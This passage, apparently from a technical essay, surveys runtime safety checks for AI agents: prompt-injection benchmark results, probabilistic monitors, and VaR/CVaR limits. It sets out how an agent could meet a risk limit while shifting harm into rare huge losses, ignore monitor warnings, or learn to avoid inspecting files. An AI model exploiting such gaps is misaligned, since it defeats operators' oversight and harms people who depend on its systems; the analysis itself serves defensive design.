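The tests mostly measured how often attackers could make an agent do something harmful. In the Agent Security Bench rows, the attacks were indirect injections, which are instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

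| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without and with the budget | Tasks completed, without and with the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench, Llama3-70B | 45.5%, 13.95% | 55.5%, 58.25% |
| Agent Security Bench, GPT-5.2 | 63.15%, 42.25% | 92%, 94.75% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 47.5%, 3.9% | 56.7%, 63.3% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.2 | 6.8%, 1.4% | 76.9%, 76.4% |

On a third benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, the budget raised GPT-5.2's safety score from 0.625 to 0.908. Most of the protection seems to come from the shared budget. Without it, indirect injections against Llama3-70B succeeded 45.5% of the time, as often as with no defence. Keeping the budget but replacing the tail measure with a plain average let 22% succeed, and using one sample instead of 200 let 26% succeed.

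These are large improvements, but the budget of 20 is not a limit on the probability of harm. The researchers tried budgets from 5 to 10,000 and chose 20 because it balanced safety and usefulness well. An operator who wants a 1% limit would have to run the agent at several budgets, count the violations at each, and pick one whose results support that limit. For GPT-5.2 on Agent Security Bench, a budget of 20 still let 42% of the attacks succeed.

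*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) does use samples to estimate a probability. It marks each sampled answer as a violation or not, and derives a bound from the share of violations. This requires a reliable way to recognise violations. Neither kind of sampling helps with facts the model doesn't have. If nothing the model has seen suggests that a folder is live, it can generate 200 outputs in which deleting it goes well.

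### Predicting where a run is heading

A check can also estimate the chance of a violation at a later step. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) does this with transition probabilities learned from recorded runs. An expert first lists yes-or-no facts that matter for safety, and each combination of answers counts as one state. The program counts how often one state follows another. It can also add one to the count of every possible transition, so that a transition missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero. It then uses these counts to calculate the probability that the run will stay safe, and intervenes when that probability drops below a threshold.

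Take an agent that is freeing up disk space while a database has only one backup. When the backup is in its usual place, suppose the agent finishes the job at the next step with probability 60%, moves the backup to a temporary disk with probability 10%, and otherwise carries on. When the backup is on the temporary disk, the agent moves it back with probability 70% and empties the disk with probability 30%. With x for the chance of eventually losing the backup from its usual place, and y for the chance from the temporary disk,

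> x = 0.1y + 0.3x and y = 0.3 + 0.7x, so x ≈ 4.8% and y ≈ 33%.

Moving the backup destroys nothing, but it raises the predicted risk from 4.8% to 33%. A monitor that requires a 90% chance of staying safe would intervene at that point, while a rule against deleting the only backup would not react until the agent tried to empty the disk.

Wang and colleagues tested their monitor on simulated household tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The monitor either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt.

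| Response | Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warning the agent preserved far more of its usefulness than stopping it, but the agent could ignore the warnings. The monitor warned the agent whenever the predicted risk was above 10%, and 14.1% of runs still ended in a violation.

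In a driving simulator, the monitor warned of traffic violations and collisions up to 15.8 seconds ahead at a threshold of 30%, with no false alarms on safe runs. But at that threshold, it doesn't warn until the predicted risk of a violation exceeds 70%. Limiting that risk to 1% would require a threshold of 99%, and the false-alarm rate was already 75% at a threshold of 50% and 100% at 70%.

Part of the problem is that Wang and colleagues learned each model from only 30 runs. They calculate that getting the predicted probability within 10 percentage points of the true one, with 95% confidence, would take 185 to 1,016 runs for the driving models and 530 to about 100,000 for the household models. Even an error of 10 points is ten times a 1% limit. The calculation also assumes that the listed facts include everything about the past that affects the future. If no listed fact distinguishes linked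 folders from ordinary ones, the program gives both the same risk.

### Combining uncertain judgements

The check often has to combine several uncertain judgements about one action. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) gives an example in which an agent is about to send an outside service a text based on two messages. A classifier estimates a 45% chance that the first message contains confidential information and a 25% chance that the second does. The company wants to block any transfer with a risk of 50% or more.

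A simple check applies the 50% threshold to each message separately and allows the transfer because both pass. But if the two judgements are independent, the chance that at least one message is confidential is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 59%. If the messages are never both confidential, that chance is 70%.

Changing the threshold applied to each message separately doesn't solve this. A threshold of 40% would block the two messages, but it would also block a text based on the first message alone, whose 45% risk is acceptable. It would still allow a text based on three messages with a 30% risk each, although their combined risk is 66% if they are independent. The check therefore has to keep the probabilities, combine them, and apply a single threshold to the result.

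Combining the separate probabilities requires some view of how the judgements depend on each other. Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate the highest probability of a violation that is consistent with those probabilities. If either of two facts is enough for a violation, this maximum is the sum of their probabilities, capped at 1 (the union bound). If a violation requires both facts, it is the smaller of the two probabilities.

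In the second example, an agent removes sensitive passages from file A, merges the result with file B, and sends the merged file to another company. File A has a 90% chance of being sensitive, file B has a 20% chance, and the removal tool fails 10% of the time. Sensitive data leaks through file A only if the file is sensitive and the tool fails, which has a probability of at most 10%. Adding the 20% for file B gives a worst-case leak probability of 30%. If the three events are assumed to be independent, the probability is 27.2%, and a check that blocks at 30% would let the file through.

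The gap can be much larger. If the agent runs the same removal tool twice, the chance that both runs fail is 1%, assuming independence. But a tool that overlooks a name once will probably overlook it again, so the true chance may be close to 10%.

An exact worst-case calculation has to cover every combination of true and false facts, and 50 facts have more than a quadrillion combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore track only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. They prove that the result is never below the exact worst case, so the shortcut can block some transfers unnecessarily but never allows one that the exact calculation would block.

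The researchers tested the method on 197 sequences of computer commands and 377 recorded agent runs, leaving out cases too large for the exact calculation. At limits of 20%, 50% and 80%, it blocked everything that the exact calculation blocked, and at most 1.7% of its blocks were unnecessary. At the 20% limit, separate thresholds caught only 72% of the command sequences that should have been blocked, and sampling that assumed independence caught 60%. However, the researchers generated the classifiers' probabilities at random, so the results measure how well each method combines probabilities, not how many real leaks it would prevent.

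The bound depends on accurate inputs. An engineer can test a tool to get an upper limit on its failure rate, for example with the rule of three, but this assumes that attackers can't make the tool fail more often. Someone also has to define how each command moves data, which is impossible to do in advance for agents that write their own scripts. On long runs, the worst-case bound can also reach 100% even if each risk is small. If an agent merges 100 files that each have a 1% chance of being sensitive, the bound is 100% and the check has to block the transfer.

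### Classifiers with known error rates

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, attach a chance constraint to a classifier that labels each possible action as safe or unsafe. They run the classifier on examples with known labels and use its error rates to work out how likely an action is to be unsafe when the classifier labels it safe. The system picks an action for which this probability is below the limit. If no action meets the limit, the system uses a default, such as braking or declining to answer.

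Suppose 1% of an agent's proposed actions are unsafe, and the classifier passes 90% of the safe actions and 10% of the unsafe ones. An action that passes then has a 0.11% chance of being unsafe, which meets a 1% limit. If 10% of the proposed actions were unsafe, that chance would be 1.2%, which exceeds the limit. The user has to supply the percentage of proposed actions that are unsafe.

Kim and colleagues also use the labelled examples to train the classifier, which would normally make its measured error rates too low. They compensate by counting an example against the classifier if a small change in the classifier's output would have changed the label. In a simulated navigation task with 10 million labelled examples, the system kept the collision rate below 1 in 10,000, and none of the methods they compared it with did. In a test with a small language model, the rate of harmful answers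 stayed below every limit they set, although they used another model to label which answers were harmful.

The guarantee requires labelled examples that closely resemble the real inputs, and the number needed can be enormous. Under the paper's formula, halving the error rates of a system with ten input measurements could take about 1,000 times as many examples.

*DreamGuard* instead sets its thresholds by the rate of false alarms. A small neural network follows the run and produces one score for immediate danger and another for danger that builds up over several steps. The developers set each threshold so that only a given share of a set of safe runs ever exceeds it. This controls how often the system interrupts safe work, if new work resembles those runs, but it doesn't limit how many violations get through.

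On the benchmark used for calibration, the system flagged 96.3% of unsafe runs and 3.7% of safe ones. With the same thresholds on AgentDojo, it flagged 76.9% of unsafe runs and 29.4% of safe ones. When it ran alongside a GPT-5.1 agent on 100 cases, the share of unsafe cases that ended safely rose from 19% to 73%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 94% to 90%.

### Comparing the checks

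| System | What its limit rests on | False alarms and lost usefulness | Delay or added computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* | Scores from rules and a language model, with no bound on probability | Task completion roughly unchanged | 2.34 times the computing |
| Wang and colleagues | Transition frequencies from 30 runs | False alarms on 0% to 100% of safe driving runs; household tasks completed fell from 59% to between 10% and 49% | Under 50 milliseconds for household tasks, about 100 for driving |
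| Solko-Breslin and colleagues | Upper limits on the error rates of tools and classifiers | Up to 1.7% of blocks unnecessary, compared with the exact calculation | 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on agent runs |
| Kim and colleagues | Labelled examples and an assumed rate of unsafe actions | Falls back on a default when no action passes | One extra, smaller model |
| *DreamGuard* | The false-alarm rate on past safe runs | False alarms on 3.7% to 29.4% of safe runs | About 25 milliseconds |

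The false-alarm rates are not all comparable. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* reports a false-positive rate of 36.7% on AgentDojo, but it also lists 43.3% for an agent with no defence, which can't raise alarms. Both numbers equal 100% minus the share of tasks completed, so they include tasks that the agent failed for reasons other than a false alarm.

False alarms matter more when violations are rare. Suppose 1% of an agent's runs would end in a violation, and a check performs as *DreamGuard* did on AgentDojo. Out of 1,000 runs, the check would stop about eight of the ten unsafe ones and interrupt about 291 of the 990 safe ones. Fewer than 3% of its alarms would be real, and a person reviewing them all may start approving everything by habit.

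The check would lower the violation rate from 1% to about 0.23%. If the rate without the check were 10%, the same check would lower it to about 2.3%. To tell whether an agent meets a limit, the operator therefore needs to know both the check's catch rate and how often the agent would cause a violation without it.

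## How an agent can keep within the limit and still gamble

An agent can stay within a perfectly enforced limit and still gamble, because every form of limit leaves out some outcomes or gives them little weight. An agent that tries to give up as little as possible to comply will shift harm into exactly those outcomes. Economists have worked this out in most detail for investors, who can do it without bad intentions.

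### What a VaR limit leaves unprotected

Basak and Shapiro, in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), studied an investor who dislikes risk in the ordinary way and cares about wealth on one future date. The chance of ending below some floor must be at most α, which is a VaR limit. The investor can buy protection against any state the market may be in on that date. Relative to its probability, protection costs most for the worst states. The best policy then treats three groups of states differently:

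- In good states, the investor does what an investor without a limit would do, but with less money, because the protection has a cost.
- In middling states, the investor has just enough protection to end exactly at the floor.
- In the worst states, the investor has no protection at all. These states have a total probability of exactly α.

The limit restricts only how often the investor falls below the floor, so the cheapest way to meet it is to leave the states that cost most to insure uninsured, up to the full probability of a shortfall that the limit allows. These states are the same whatever the investor's wealth or attitude to risk.

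In one of their examples, the floor is 90% of starting wealth and α is 1%. By their formulas, an investor who starts with $100 has a 28% chance of ending below $90 without the limit. The limit cuts that chance to 1%. But in the worst 1% of cases, the investor ends with about $35 on average, compared with about $40 without the limit, because some of the money was used to protect against moderate losses. With the limit, the investor never ends with between about $40 and $90.

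In the cases that Basak and Shapiro calculated, losses in the worst states were only 1% to 10% larger under the VaR limit than with no limit. They also considered a cap on the cost of insuring every shortfall below the floor. An investor under that cap buys some protection even for the worst states, and ends up better off in them than an investor with no limit. Losses under the VaR limit were often two to ten times as large as under this cap.

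The VaR limit can also encourage a last bet. When it is still unclear whether the investor will reach the floor, the best policy may be to hold more shares than they would without a limit, because a small shortfall counts against the limit as much as a large one. The cap on insurance costs never has this effect.

A storage agent with a fixed budget for backups could behave the same way. To keep the chance of a serious loss below 1%, it might back up hundreds of small folders and leave out one huge archive that is expensive to copy, as long as the archive's chance of failing fits within the 1%.

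### Limited liability

The investor in this model still minds each further dollar of loss more than the last, but many real decision-makers don't. A trader who ruins a bank loses a job and a reputation, and the bank's shareholders lose at most what they invested. *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management* (Armstrong and Brigo, 2017) points out that this limited liability can make it rational to take enormous risks with other people's money. Limited liability also produces preferences much like those the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky observed in people, for whom each further unit of loss matters less than the one before.

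A developer can put an AI agent in this position without meaning to. Training programs often keep penalties within a fixed range so that learning stays stable, and the agent then gets no extra penalty for a loss beyond that range. Shutdown has the same effect if it is the worst thing that can happen to the agent. The violation clause for the storage agent stops all copies from deleting after a first violation, whether they have destroyed one live folder or all of them. Under Forethought's proposal to pay agents wages, an agent that can lose a year's wages has nothing more to lose after the first accident. A reward can also leave out harm beyond some size because nobody measures it, for instance if the reward includes the company's own costs but not its customers'.

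None of these agents wants a disaster. Each simply has no reason to prefer a large one to an enormous one.

### Why a CVaR limit may not help

CVaR accounts for the size of losses, but for rare losses, a CVaR limit of $500,000 at 1% only limits expected loss to $5,000. It therefore allows both a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $5 million and a 1-in-a-million chance of losing $5 billion.

Suppose an agent runs software that many companies depend on. Its reward includes a penalty equal to the loss, capped at $1 million. The agent can save money by leaving out protection against one of three disasters.

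| Chance of the disaster | Loss | CVaR at 1%, before counting the saving | Agent's expected penalty | Saving | Average squared loss, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $5 million | $500,000 | $1,000 | $10,000 | 0.025 |
| 1 in a million | $5 billion | $500,000 | $1 | $100,000 | 25 |
| 1 in a billion | $5 trillion | $500,000 | $0.001 | $1 million | 25,000 |

The saving grows because protection against rarer disasters costs more per dollar of expected loss, from $2 in the top row to $200 in the bottom row. The CVaR limit does not distinguish between the three gambles, so the agent picks the last, which saves the most. An agent that counted every dollar of loss would do the same, since the $1 million saving is far more than the expected loss of $5,000. The ceiling on the penalty makes matters worse, because the agent would then accept the last gamble even to save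 one cent.

Armstrong and Brigo proved a general version of this. Their theorem has three conditions:

- For large losses, the agent's penalty grows no faster than some power of the loss below 1, such as its square root. Any penalty with a ceiling qualifies.
- The payment for bearing a loss, per dollar of expected loss, grows without bound towards the worst states.
- The agent can buy or sell any pattern of gains and losses at its market price, in any quantity.

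Under these conditions, a CVaR limit doesn't lower the best utility the agent can approach. Neither does a VaR limit, which is weaker.

The proof uses a very simple gamble. The agent gains G in nearly every case and loses K with a probability p, which is smaller than α. With b for the limit, the gamble passes if

> (pK − (α − p)G) / α ≤ b.

Suppose the agent always takes the largest K that passes. As p shrinks, K grows, and the product pK settles at α(b + G). The payment for bearing this loss is pK times a rate that rises without bound, so it can eventually finance any gain G. Meanwhile the agent's expected penalty is at most a constant times

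> p · K^η = p^(1−η) · (pK)^η,

where η is the power in the first condition. Since η is below 1 and pK stays roughly constant, the penalty shrinks to zero. With a square-root penalty, a loss that is 100 times rarer and 100 times larger costs the agent a tenth as much.

The payment doesn't have to rise forever. Armstrong and Brigo (2020), in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures*, traced the problem to positive homogeneity, the property that ten times the loss is exactly ten times the risk. Suppose a gamble pays m dollars for each dollar of expected loss. If the payment counts as a gain, the CVaR is

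> pK/α − m·pK = pK · (1/α − m).

Once m reaches 1/α, which is 100 for a 1% limit, this is zero or negative, and the agent can multiply the gamble by any number and still pass. The last gamble in the table pays 200 dollars per dollar of expected loss, so a version ten times larger would also pass. Armstrong and Brigo show that a limit based on a coherent risk measure fails against the most reckless trader, who counts gains in full and ignores losses, exactly when the market offers a gamble like this.

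They looked for such gambles in the prices of options on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, on five days in February 2014. They used two models of where the index might end up to search for the lowest α at which a gamble could cost nothing and have a CVaR of zero or less. It was never above 0.39%, so a 1% CVaR limit would have failed on all five days. The estimates were noisy, with two runs of the same model for the same day giving 0.29% and less than 0.01%. The test also assumed that a trader could buy any amount at the listed price. But in a market where all returns are normally distributed, a 1% limit fails only if the best investment's average extra return is more than 2.665 times its standard deviation. They consider a ratio that high unrealistic over a year or less.

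### How much of this applies outside financial markets

According to *Expected shortfall is ineffective against tail-risk seekers* (Armstrong, 2019), the result depends on how wide a range of gambles the market offers and how far its prices depart from the true probabilities. Most AI agents have far fewer gambles to choose from than an options trader. A storage agent can lose only what the storage holds and whatever depends on it, and it gets no greater reward for risking rarer disasters. To gamble this way, it would also have to distinguish a 1-in-a-million risk from a 1-in-a-billion one, which few agents can do reliably.

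A weaker form of the same incentive can still exist. Precautions against very rare disasters, such as a second data centre or a review by an outside expert, often cost much more than the average loss they prevent. An agent with a budget and a deadline gains by skipping them, and it doesn't have to estimate tiny probabilities to do so. If training rewards low cost and measures CVaR on 1,000 sampled runs, a policy that loses $5 billion in one run in a million will almost always show a CVaR of zero.

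Armstrong and Brigo accept that their markets are idealised. In their model, the trader's gambles become infinitely bad for a cautious risk manager, but Armstrong and Brigo expect the gambles to be only very bad in practice. They still think anyone who relies on CVaR alone should have to explain which features of the real market make it work.

These results come from mathematics and market prices, not from trained agents. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* shows that an optimiser can exploit a probability allowance, because its controllers deliberately committed violations in some runs, but it doesn't show an optimiser moving towards rarer and larger losses. A fairly simple way to test this directly would be to offer an agent several precautions it could skip, all with the same CVaR but with losses of very different sizes, and see whether its choices change when the ceiling on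 its penalty moves.

### A limit that grows faster than the loss

The most thoroughly analysed repair is a limit on expected concave utility, such as the average squared loss in the table. With a limit of 1, only the first gamble passes. The agent could shrink the other two until they pass, but it would gain little by doing so. Under the squared-loss limit alone, and at the table's rates of saving, rarer disasters become less attractive instead of more, because the largest permitted gamble saves about $63,000 when the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, $20,000 when it is 1 in a million and $6,300 when it is 1 in a billion.

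The penalty has to grow fast enough to outweigh the payments available. Armstrong and Brigo give the exact condition for penalties of the form loss^γ, with γ above 1. In the table, the saving per dollar of expected loss rises tenfold each time the disaster becomes 1,000 times rarer, so γ must be above 1.5. In the Black-Scholes model, the standard model of share and option prices, any γ above 1 is enough. Armstrong and Brigo also show that in a market with a finite number of assets and no gap between buying and selling prices, such a limit fails only if the market offers a chance of profit with no cost and no possible loss.

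The repair works only if the operator's scale of loss has no upper limit. If the company records every loss above $10 million as "bankruptcy, $10 million", the squared loss also stops growing at $10 million, and the agent can again move harm beyond that point.

Basak and Shapiro's cap on the cost of insurance addresses the same problem by limiting what the agent can earn from taking risks. In the table's example, the company could let the agent leave out protection worth at most $20,000 in total. The agent could then take only the first gamble, and nobody would have to estimate how likely the disasters are. But someone would have to price the missing protection, which is hard for harms that nobody insures.

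### Checking the limit all the time

A limit on the final result leaves the agent free to take any path to it. *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators* (Armstrong, Brigo and Tse, 2020) instead applies VaR and CVaR limits at every moment, to the loss that a trader's current holdings could cause over a short window. This usually works for a trader who can hold only shares and safe bonds. The limit reduces what the trader can achieve if the shares' Sharpe ratio (their average extra return divided by its standard deviation) is below a certain value. For a 1% CVaR limit and a one-month window, that value works out at about 9 on a yearly basis, far above the ratio that ordinary investments offer.

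Such a limit works by capping how much the trader can hold at any time, but the trader still gambles within the cap. When shares earn no more than bonds on average, the trader's best policy is to bet the maximum whenever the portfolio is worth less than some threshold and to stop betting above it. In another example, a limit above roughly 130% of the starting capital made a cautious manager worse off than if the trader had not traded at all.

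How often the limit is checked seems to matter. Basak and Shapiro report that a VaR limit applied repeatedly still leaves the worst states unprotected. But Armstrong and colleagues cite work by Cuoco, He and Issaenko in which continuously re-evaluating VaR reduced the investor's risk throughout.

They also argue that the repair fails again if the trader can use options. The trader can always sell a contract that will almost certainly cost nothing within the window but could cost a fortune, then sell another when it expires. A cap on each step an AI agent takes has a similar weakness. A rule that no command may touch more than ten files restricts an agent that does its damage file by file, but it does little about a single command that changes who can read the whole customer database, because that one command carries a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

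### Several limits and a hard cap

Combining limits doesn't always stop these gambles. All three gambles in the table, including the one that could lose $5 trillion, satisfy both limits that the company set for moving its customer records (a CVaR of $500,000 and a 1-in-a-million cap on the chance of losing more than $100 million). Adding a CVaR limit at a level of 1 in 100,000 makes it harder to find a gamble that can grow indefinitely, because the gamble must pay $100,000 per dollar of expected loss instead of $100. Such a gamble is still possible in principle.

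A staircase of probability limits has a similar weakness at its last step, because nothing restricts how large a loss can be beyond that point. A staircase as steep as the Dutch nuclear rule would have to continue forever to discourage rare disasters of every size.

A hard cap on the largest possible loss removes most of the agent's remaining incentive to gamble. Suppose the company arranges its systems so that the agent can't lose more than $10 million, and keeps the CVaR limit. At the rates in the table, a 1-in-a-billion gamble then saves only $2, and the most the agent can save with any single gamble falls from $1 million to about $12,600. If the penalty in the agent's reward also keeps growing for losses up to $10 million, the agent can no longer ignore any losses.

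The company has to enforce the cap through how it sets up its systems, because a prediction that losses will stay below $10 million is just another probability estimate. It can give the agent access to only part of the data, keep backups the agent cannot delete, and limit the agent's spending. Basak and Shapiro's model includes such a cap as a VaR limit with α set to zero. An investor under that limit ends up richer in the worst states than one with no limit, but poorer in the good states, because the investor pays for protection in every state. If the floor on the investor's wealth is too high, no policy the investor can afford will meet it.

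A company can't put a hard cap on some harms and still let the agent do its job. An agent that moves bank details has to be able to read them, and if it publishes them, restoring a backup won't make them secret again. The company can still cap how many customers' details the agent can reach at once. For example, it can have the agent move the records in batches of 1,000, with access that expires after each batch.

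## What happens to the limit when the agent learns something

An agent's probabilities change whenever it opens a file, runs a test or asks someone a question. A folder may have a 1% chance of being live before the agent looks inside, and a 0% or 100% chance afterwards. Whoever sets a limit on the probability of a violation therefore has to specify whether it applies before or after the agent looks. Both choices have awkward consequences, and one of them can give the agent a reason not to look.

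### A free test that the agent would pay to avoid

Suppose the storage agent can either delete or compress an old archive. Deleting it saves $10,000, but there is a 1% chance that the archive is live, and deleting a live archive is a violation. Compressing it saves $5,000 and is always safe. The agent maximises its expected saving under a 1% limit on the probability of a violation, so it deletes the archive.

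Now suppose a free test reveals for certain whether the archive is live. In 99% of cases it is dead, and the agent deletes it. In the other 1%, deleting it would be a certain violation, so the agent has to compress it instead. The expected saving is

> 0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $5,000 = $9,950.

The test cuts the probability of a violation from 1% to zero, but the agent would pay up to $50 to avoid the test because its objective includes only savings.

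Free information normally can't hurt a decision-maker, because they can ignore it and do what they would have done without it. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) shows that free information can harm cautious agents that know only a range of probabilities if they can't ignore it. The storage agent has the same problem, because the limit forbids it to delete an archive it knows is live.

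The agent has a reason to avoid a test only when it is already allowed to delete the item untested. If the archive had a 2% chance of being live, the agent could not delete it untested, and it would have a reason to run the test, which would raise the expected saving from $5,000 to $9,900.

Training could teach an agent to avoid looking at information even if the agent never reasons about doing so. Suppose developers train an agent alongside a program that blocks deletions with an estimated risk above 1%, and the program bases its estimate only on what the agent has seen. An agent that opens fewer folders may then have fewer deletions blocked and save more, so the training would reward it for not looking.

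### The dispute over Blau's dilemma

The problem has been known since 1974. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gave an example in which sample information had a negative value and perfect information was even worse. The archive example can show the same pattern. Suppose a free test recognises half of all live archives and never raises a false alarm. It stops the deletion in 0.5% of cases, so it lowers the expected saving by $25, compared with $50 for the perfect test. The agent therefore ranks having no test first, this test second and the perfect test last.

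Charnes and Cooper, who had introduced chance constraints, disputed this in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in "Stochastic Programming" and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). Hogan, Morris and Thompson went further than Blau in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming* (1981), calling the method "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper replied in *Response to "Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming"* (1983) that the example behind this verdict was in error. Hogan, Morris and Thompson answered in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (1984) that this point was tangential and did not change their conclusions.

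In *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985), Jagannathan tried to remove the problem by replacing the limit with a utility function that trades cost against the probability of a violation. Under such a function, information never has negative value. LaValle objected in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* (1987) that the utility problem is not equivalent to the original one, so this result does not refute Blau. Jagannathan replied in *Response* (1987) that LaValle had relied on an incorrectly stated result. Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information under a chance constraint.

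Jagannathan and LaValle debated whether one problem can be translated into another. The archive example doesn't depend on the answer, since anyone can check its arithmetic. Schmidt, Lorenz and colleagues (2011) reviewed the dispute for climate policy in *Climate Targets under Uncertainty* and also side with Blau and LaValle. They cite a theorem by Wakker that if a decision rule violates the independence axiom of expected utility, information can leave a decision-maker worse off, provided the decision-maker correctly foresees later choices and, when making them, considers only what can still happen. The axiom says that mixing the same third gamble into two options should not change which one is better, and chance constraints violate it.

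### Applying the limit before the agent looks

One option is to apply the limit to the probability of a violation averaged over everything the agent might learn. The storage agent can then take the test, find that the archive is live, and delete it anyway, because the probability of a violation across all possible test results is still 1%. The agent no longer has a reason to avoid the test, but in 1% of cases it knowingly destroys live data.

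Schmidt and colleagues show that this can lead to strange plans for meeting a global warming target. In their example, the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases is low, medium or high with equal probability, and the chance of crossing the target may be at most 50%. If the limit applies on average, the cheapest plan after learning the true sensitivity includes making no effort when it is high. The overall chance of crossing the target is then one in three, which is within the limit. Schmidt and colleagues find it questionable to give up in the worst case merely because things would have gone well in the others.

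If the limit instead applies after new information arrives, it may be impossible to meet. Suppose no policy can stay below the target when the sensitivity is high. A policy can satisfy the 50% limit before anyone learns the sensitivity, but no policy can satisfy it once people learn that the sensitivity is high. The storage agent's violation clause has a fallback rule for such cases, and an agent that learns a lot may need that rule often.

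*Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes the same behaviour in robot planning and calls it "stochastic self-destruction". In its example, a rover chooses between two tunnels and may suffer at most 5 units of damage on average. Tunnel A is more rewarding but has a 50% chance of being rocky, which costs 10 units, while tunnel B is safe. A sensor detects rocks correctly 80% of the time. If it reports rocks in tunnel A, the expected damage there is 8, and otherwise it is 2. The average is exactly 5, so the best policy enters tunnel A whatever the sensor reports. A rover that planned again after the sensor reported rocks would choose tunnel B.

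Ho and colleagues propose requiring past damage plus expected future damage to stay within the limit after every observation. In their tests, this removed the self-destructive behaviour and kept rewards competitive. But this rule brings back Blau's dilemma, in which a rover without a sensor is allowed to always take tunnel A, while a rover with one must take the less rewarding tunnel half the time.

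A limit on risk as assessed beforehand can also be too strict after good news. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyses an example by Haviv in which a system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states on average. Half the time, chance puts the system on a track where it unavoidably spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise, it can choose an option that earns $20 per step and puts it in bad states 10% of the time. That would bring the average across both tracks to 15%, so the system has to settle for an option that earns $10, even though it already knows it has avoided the bad track. Chong and colleagues calculate that the possibility of the bad track leaves a limit of only 5% for the good one. They conclude that constraints should cover only what the decision-maker can control.

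### Putting a price on the violation

The other way out is to subtract a price k for each violation from the saving, like the price λ that training methods use to enforce a limit. Deleting the archive untested is then worth $10,000 − 0.01k. With the test, the agent compresses a live archive if k is above $5,000, and its expected score is $9,950. The test is therefore worth taking when

> $9,950 > $10,000 − 0.01k, which means k > $5,000.

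| Price of a violation | Score without the test | Score with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $9,980 (delete) | $9,980 (delete even if live) | $0 |
| $100,000 | $9,000 (delete) | $9,950 | $950 |
| $1 million | $5,000 (compress) | $9,950 | $4,950 |

The value of the test is never negative, because the agent maximises an expected value and can ignore the result. Schmidt and colleagues recommend this approach for climate targets and call it cost-risk analysis. They found no convincing version with a non-linear trade-off that was still equivalent to maximising expected utility. However, the penalty for a violation can depend on how far and for how long the temperature exceeds the target.

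Someone has to choose the price, which Schmidt and colleagues admit is hard. Using a price also gives up the guarantee of a fixed limit. In practice, the two approaches may recommend similar actions. According to the University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026), pricing the risk and fixing the target gave nearly equivalent results in an updated climate-economy model.

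A company can also use both, by having the agent use the price to decide what to inspect and the limit to decide what it may delete. At any price above $5,000, the agent takes the test and never deletes an archive it knows is live.

### A plan that the agent abandons halfway

New information can also make an agent abandon a plan it chose using its own risk measure. Suppose an agent is moving a database. There is a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong and the loss is zero, and a 10% chance that a fault appears halfway. If a fault appears, the agent can repair the copy, with a 90% chance of losing $1,000 and a 10% chance of losing $4,000, or start again, which always loses $2,000. The company limits the average loss in the worst 10% of cases (the CVaR at 10%) to $1,500.

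| Response to a fault | CVaR at the start | CVaR after the fault appears |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the copy | $1,300 | $4,000 |
| Start again | $2,000 | $2,000 |

At the start, the worst 10% of cases are exactly those with a fault, so the CVaR of repairing is the average loss after a fault, 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $4,000 = $1,300, which meets the limit. Once a fault has appeared, repairing loses $4,000 in the worst 10% of the remaining cases, so the agent prefers to start again. An agent that re-evaluates this way always starts again after a fault. Measured from the start, this policy has a CVaR of $2,000, which breaks the limit, and an average loss of $200 instead of $130.

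The example is adapted from *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021), which states it in terms of rewards. In this example, CVaR lacks *time consistency*. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024) defines this property to mean that if two courses of events are identical up to some later time, and the first looks at least as good as the second from then on, the first should not look riskier now.

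One remedy is for the agent to commit to its original plan by adjusting α as it goes. In the example, α rises from 10% to 100% after a fault, so the agent compares average losses and repairs the copy. But a committed agent can look reckless in the middle of a run. Gagne and Dayan simulated an agent walking towards a goal above a pit of lava. After slipping to the row next to the pit, the committed agent still headed for the goal, although an agent that started in that row with the same α would have turned back.

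### Nested risk measures

Ruszczyński's remedy, which *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (2015) reviews, is to measure risk one step at a time, from the end of the task back to the beginning. With Lₜ for the loss at step t and ρₜ for the risk measure at that step, the nested risk is

> ρ₁(L₁ + ρ₂(L₂ + ρ₃(L₃ + …))).

In the database example, the agent first evaluates its options after a fault. Repairing scores $4,000 and starting again scores $2,000, so it would start again. It then evaluates the first step, which leads to zero with probability 90% and to $2,000 with probability 10%, so its CVaR at 10% is $2,000. The agent knows from the beginning that it would start again after a fault, and it never changes its mind. Because $2,000 exceeds the $1,500 limit, it would not begin the move.

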